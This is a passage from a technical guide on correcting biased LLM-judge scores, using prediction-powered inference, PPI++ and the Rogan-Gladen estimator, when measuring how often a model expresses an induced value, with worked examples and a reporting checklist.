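Raters should label outputs from before and after the induction, in mixed order and without knowing which are which. Wei also recommends reading the cases where the metric and people disagree most, and found even five or ten of them useful. If a judge that scores outputs for tradition gives credit for every mention of the word, a few such cases would probably reveal it.

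However, raters will repeat any mistake in the guidelines' definition of the value. One check is to have a few people label some responses without the guidelines. People also disagree about values, as Epstein and colleagues found, so a study needs several raters per response, which makes labelling thousands of responses expensive. A cheaper compromise is to have people label a sample and the judge score the rest, with a statistical correction to the judge's scores.

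### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose a judge finds tradition in 60% of 2,000 responses from an induced model. People label another 200 responses, drawn at random from the same model's outputs. The judge finds tradition in 58% of these and people find it in 42%, so the judge overcounts by 16 percentage points. Subtracting this error gives the corrected frequency:

0.60 - (0.58 - 0.42) = 0.44

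This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. They trace the calculation for averages to the "difference estimator" in survey statistics. It doesn't require an accurate judge, but it does make other assumptions:

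- **The sample represents the rest.** If the developer picks responses to cover unusual cases, the judge's average error on them may differ from its error overall, and the calculation needs weights.
- **The judge is independent of the labels.** If the developer revised the judge's prompt until it matched these 200 labels, the measured error will be too small.
- **The human labels are the standard.** Suppose 42% is the majority vote, and at least one rater found tradition in 55% of the sample. Under that more generous rule, the corrected frequency would be 0.60 - (0.58 - 0.55) = 0.57.
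- **The responses are independent.** If several answer the same prompt, the standard errors must allow for that.

The 95% confidence interval extends this far on each side of the estimate:

1.96 × √(s²ₑ/n + s²ⱼ/N)

Here n is the number of labelled responses and N the number of unlabelled ones. s²ₑ is the variance of the judge's errors on the labelled responses, and s²ⱼ is the variance of its scores. Suppose the judge found tradition in 40 of the 200 labelled responses where people did not, and people found it in another 8 where the judge did not. The interval is then 44% plus or minus 6.8 points. The 200 human labels alone give 42%, also plus or minus 6.8 points. The judge was wrong so often that its 2,000 scores added almost no precision.

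With a worse judge, the corrected interval can even be wider than the one from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge a weight, λ, which the method chooses from the data:

corrected frequency = 0.42 + λ(0.60 - 0.58)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original 0.44. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the best weight, which is about 0.5 here. The estimate is then 43% plus or minus 5.8 points, about as precise as an estimate from 280 human labels alone. The judge's 2,000 scores therefore add about as much precision as 80 extra human labels would.

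Very small samples are unreliable even with this method. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces a software tool that doesn't report corrected judge statistics when there are fewer than 15 labelled items. In the paper's simulations, tests on corrected scores kept false alarms at about the intended rate, while tests on raw judge scores produced too many.

### Why error rates from before the induction can fail

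To save money, a developer might measure the judge's errors once, on the original model, and use the result to correct every later version. Subtracting the average error isn't suitable for this, because that error changes when the value becomes more or less common. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from medical screening, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which uses two error rates instead. If θ is the true frequency of the value, d the share of responses with the value that the judge detects, and f the share of responses without it that the judge wrongly flags, then

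observed frequency = θd + (1 - θ)f

and therefore

θ = (observed frequency - f) / (d - f)

Suppose that 100 of a model's 300 responses express tradition. The judge detects 80% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the other 200. In total, it flags 80 + 40 = 120 responses, or 40%. The correction gives (0.40 - 0.20) / (0.80 - 0.20), which is the true frequency of one third.

Now suppose an induction makes the model mention tradition more often without changing its advice. The same number of responses express the value, and the judge still detects 80% of them, but it now wrongly flags half of the others. It reports 80 + 100 = 180 responses, or 60%, which is 20 percentage points higher than before even though the model expresses the value no more often.

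Using the old error rates makes this worse. The corrected estimate is (0.60 - 0.20) / (0.80 - 0.20), or 67%, so the developer would conclude that the value had become twice as common. The table compares both corrections when all the human labels come from the original model.

| Situation | True frequency | Judge's score | Subtracting the old average error | Using the old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
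| Before induction | 33% | 40% | 33% | 33% |
| Value becomes common, error rates stay the same | 80% | 68% | 61% | 80% |
| Only mentions of the value increase | 33% | 60% | 53% | 67% |

The Rogan-Gladen correction works when only the frequency of the value changes, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. But it requires the judge's error rates to stay the same, and an induction can easily change them by changing the wording.

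*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can happen with real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers, and both judges were much better at grading Qwen. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. *PPI++* with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the real gap. Even with fresh labels, a comparison may therefore be inaccurate when the judge is very poor.

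Those were two different models rather than one model before and after an induction, so the change in error rates may usually be smaller for an induced value. Checking for a change takes only a few new labels. In the tradition example, 50 newly labelled responses would include about 33 without the value. The judge would wrongly flag about 17 of these, compared with about 7 at the old error rate, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

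The safest approach is therefore to label a random sample from each version, correct each frequency separately, and subtract. Fiedler found *PPI++* with separate labels the most reliable of the methods he compared. Sometimes the judge isn't worth using. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. None was accurate enough for their correction to give a more precise result than the same number of human labels alone.

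### What a study should report

Fiedler provides a checklist for reporting judge-based evaluations, mostly about error rates and uncertainty. For an induced value, readers also need to know how the judge is related to the model and its training. A study should report:

- the definition of the value and the judge's full prompt, including any examples and their labels
- which models wrote or selected the training data, which model judged the outputs, and any known relationship between them
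- what the judge received besides the response, such as the user's question or the instruction to express the value
- the frequency of the target value and of other values before and after the induction, on the same prompts
- how many outputs people labelled from each version, how the researchers chose them and merged the labels, and how far the raters agreed
- the judge's detection rate and false-positive rate for each version, with confidence intervals
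- the raw and corrected scores, the correction method, and which sources of uncertainty the intervals include
- each judge's separate results, if there was a panel
- how many prompts, settings or model versions the developer tried before choosing the one in the results
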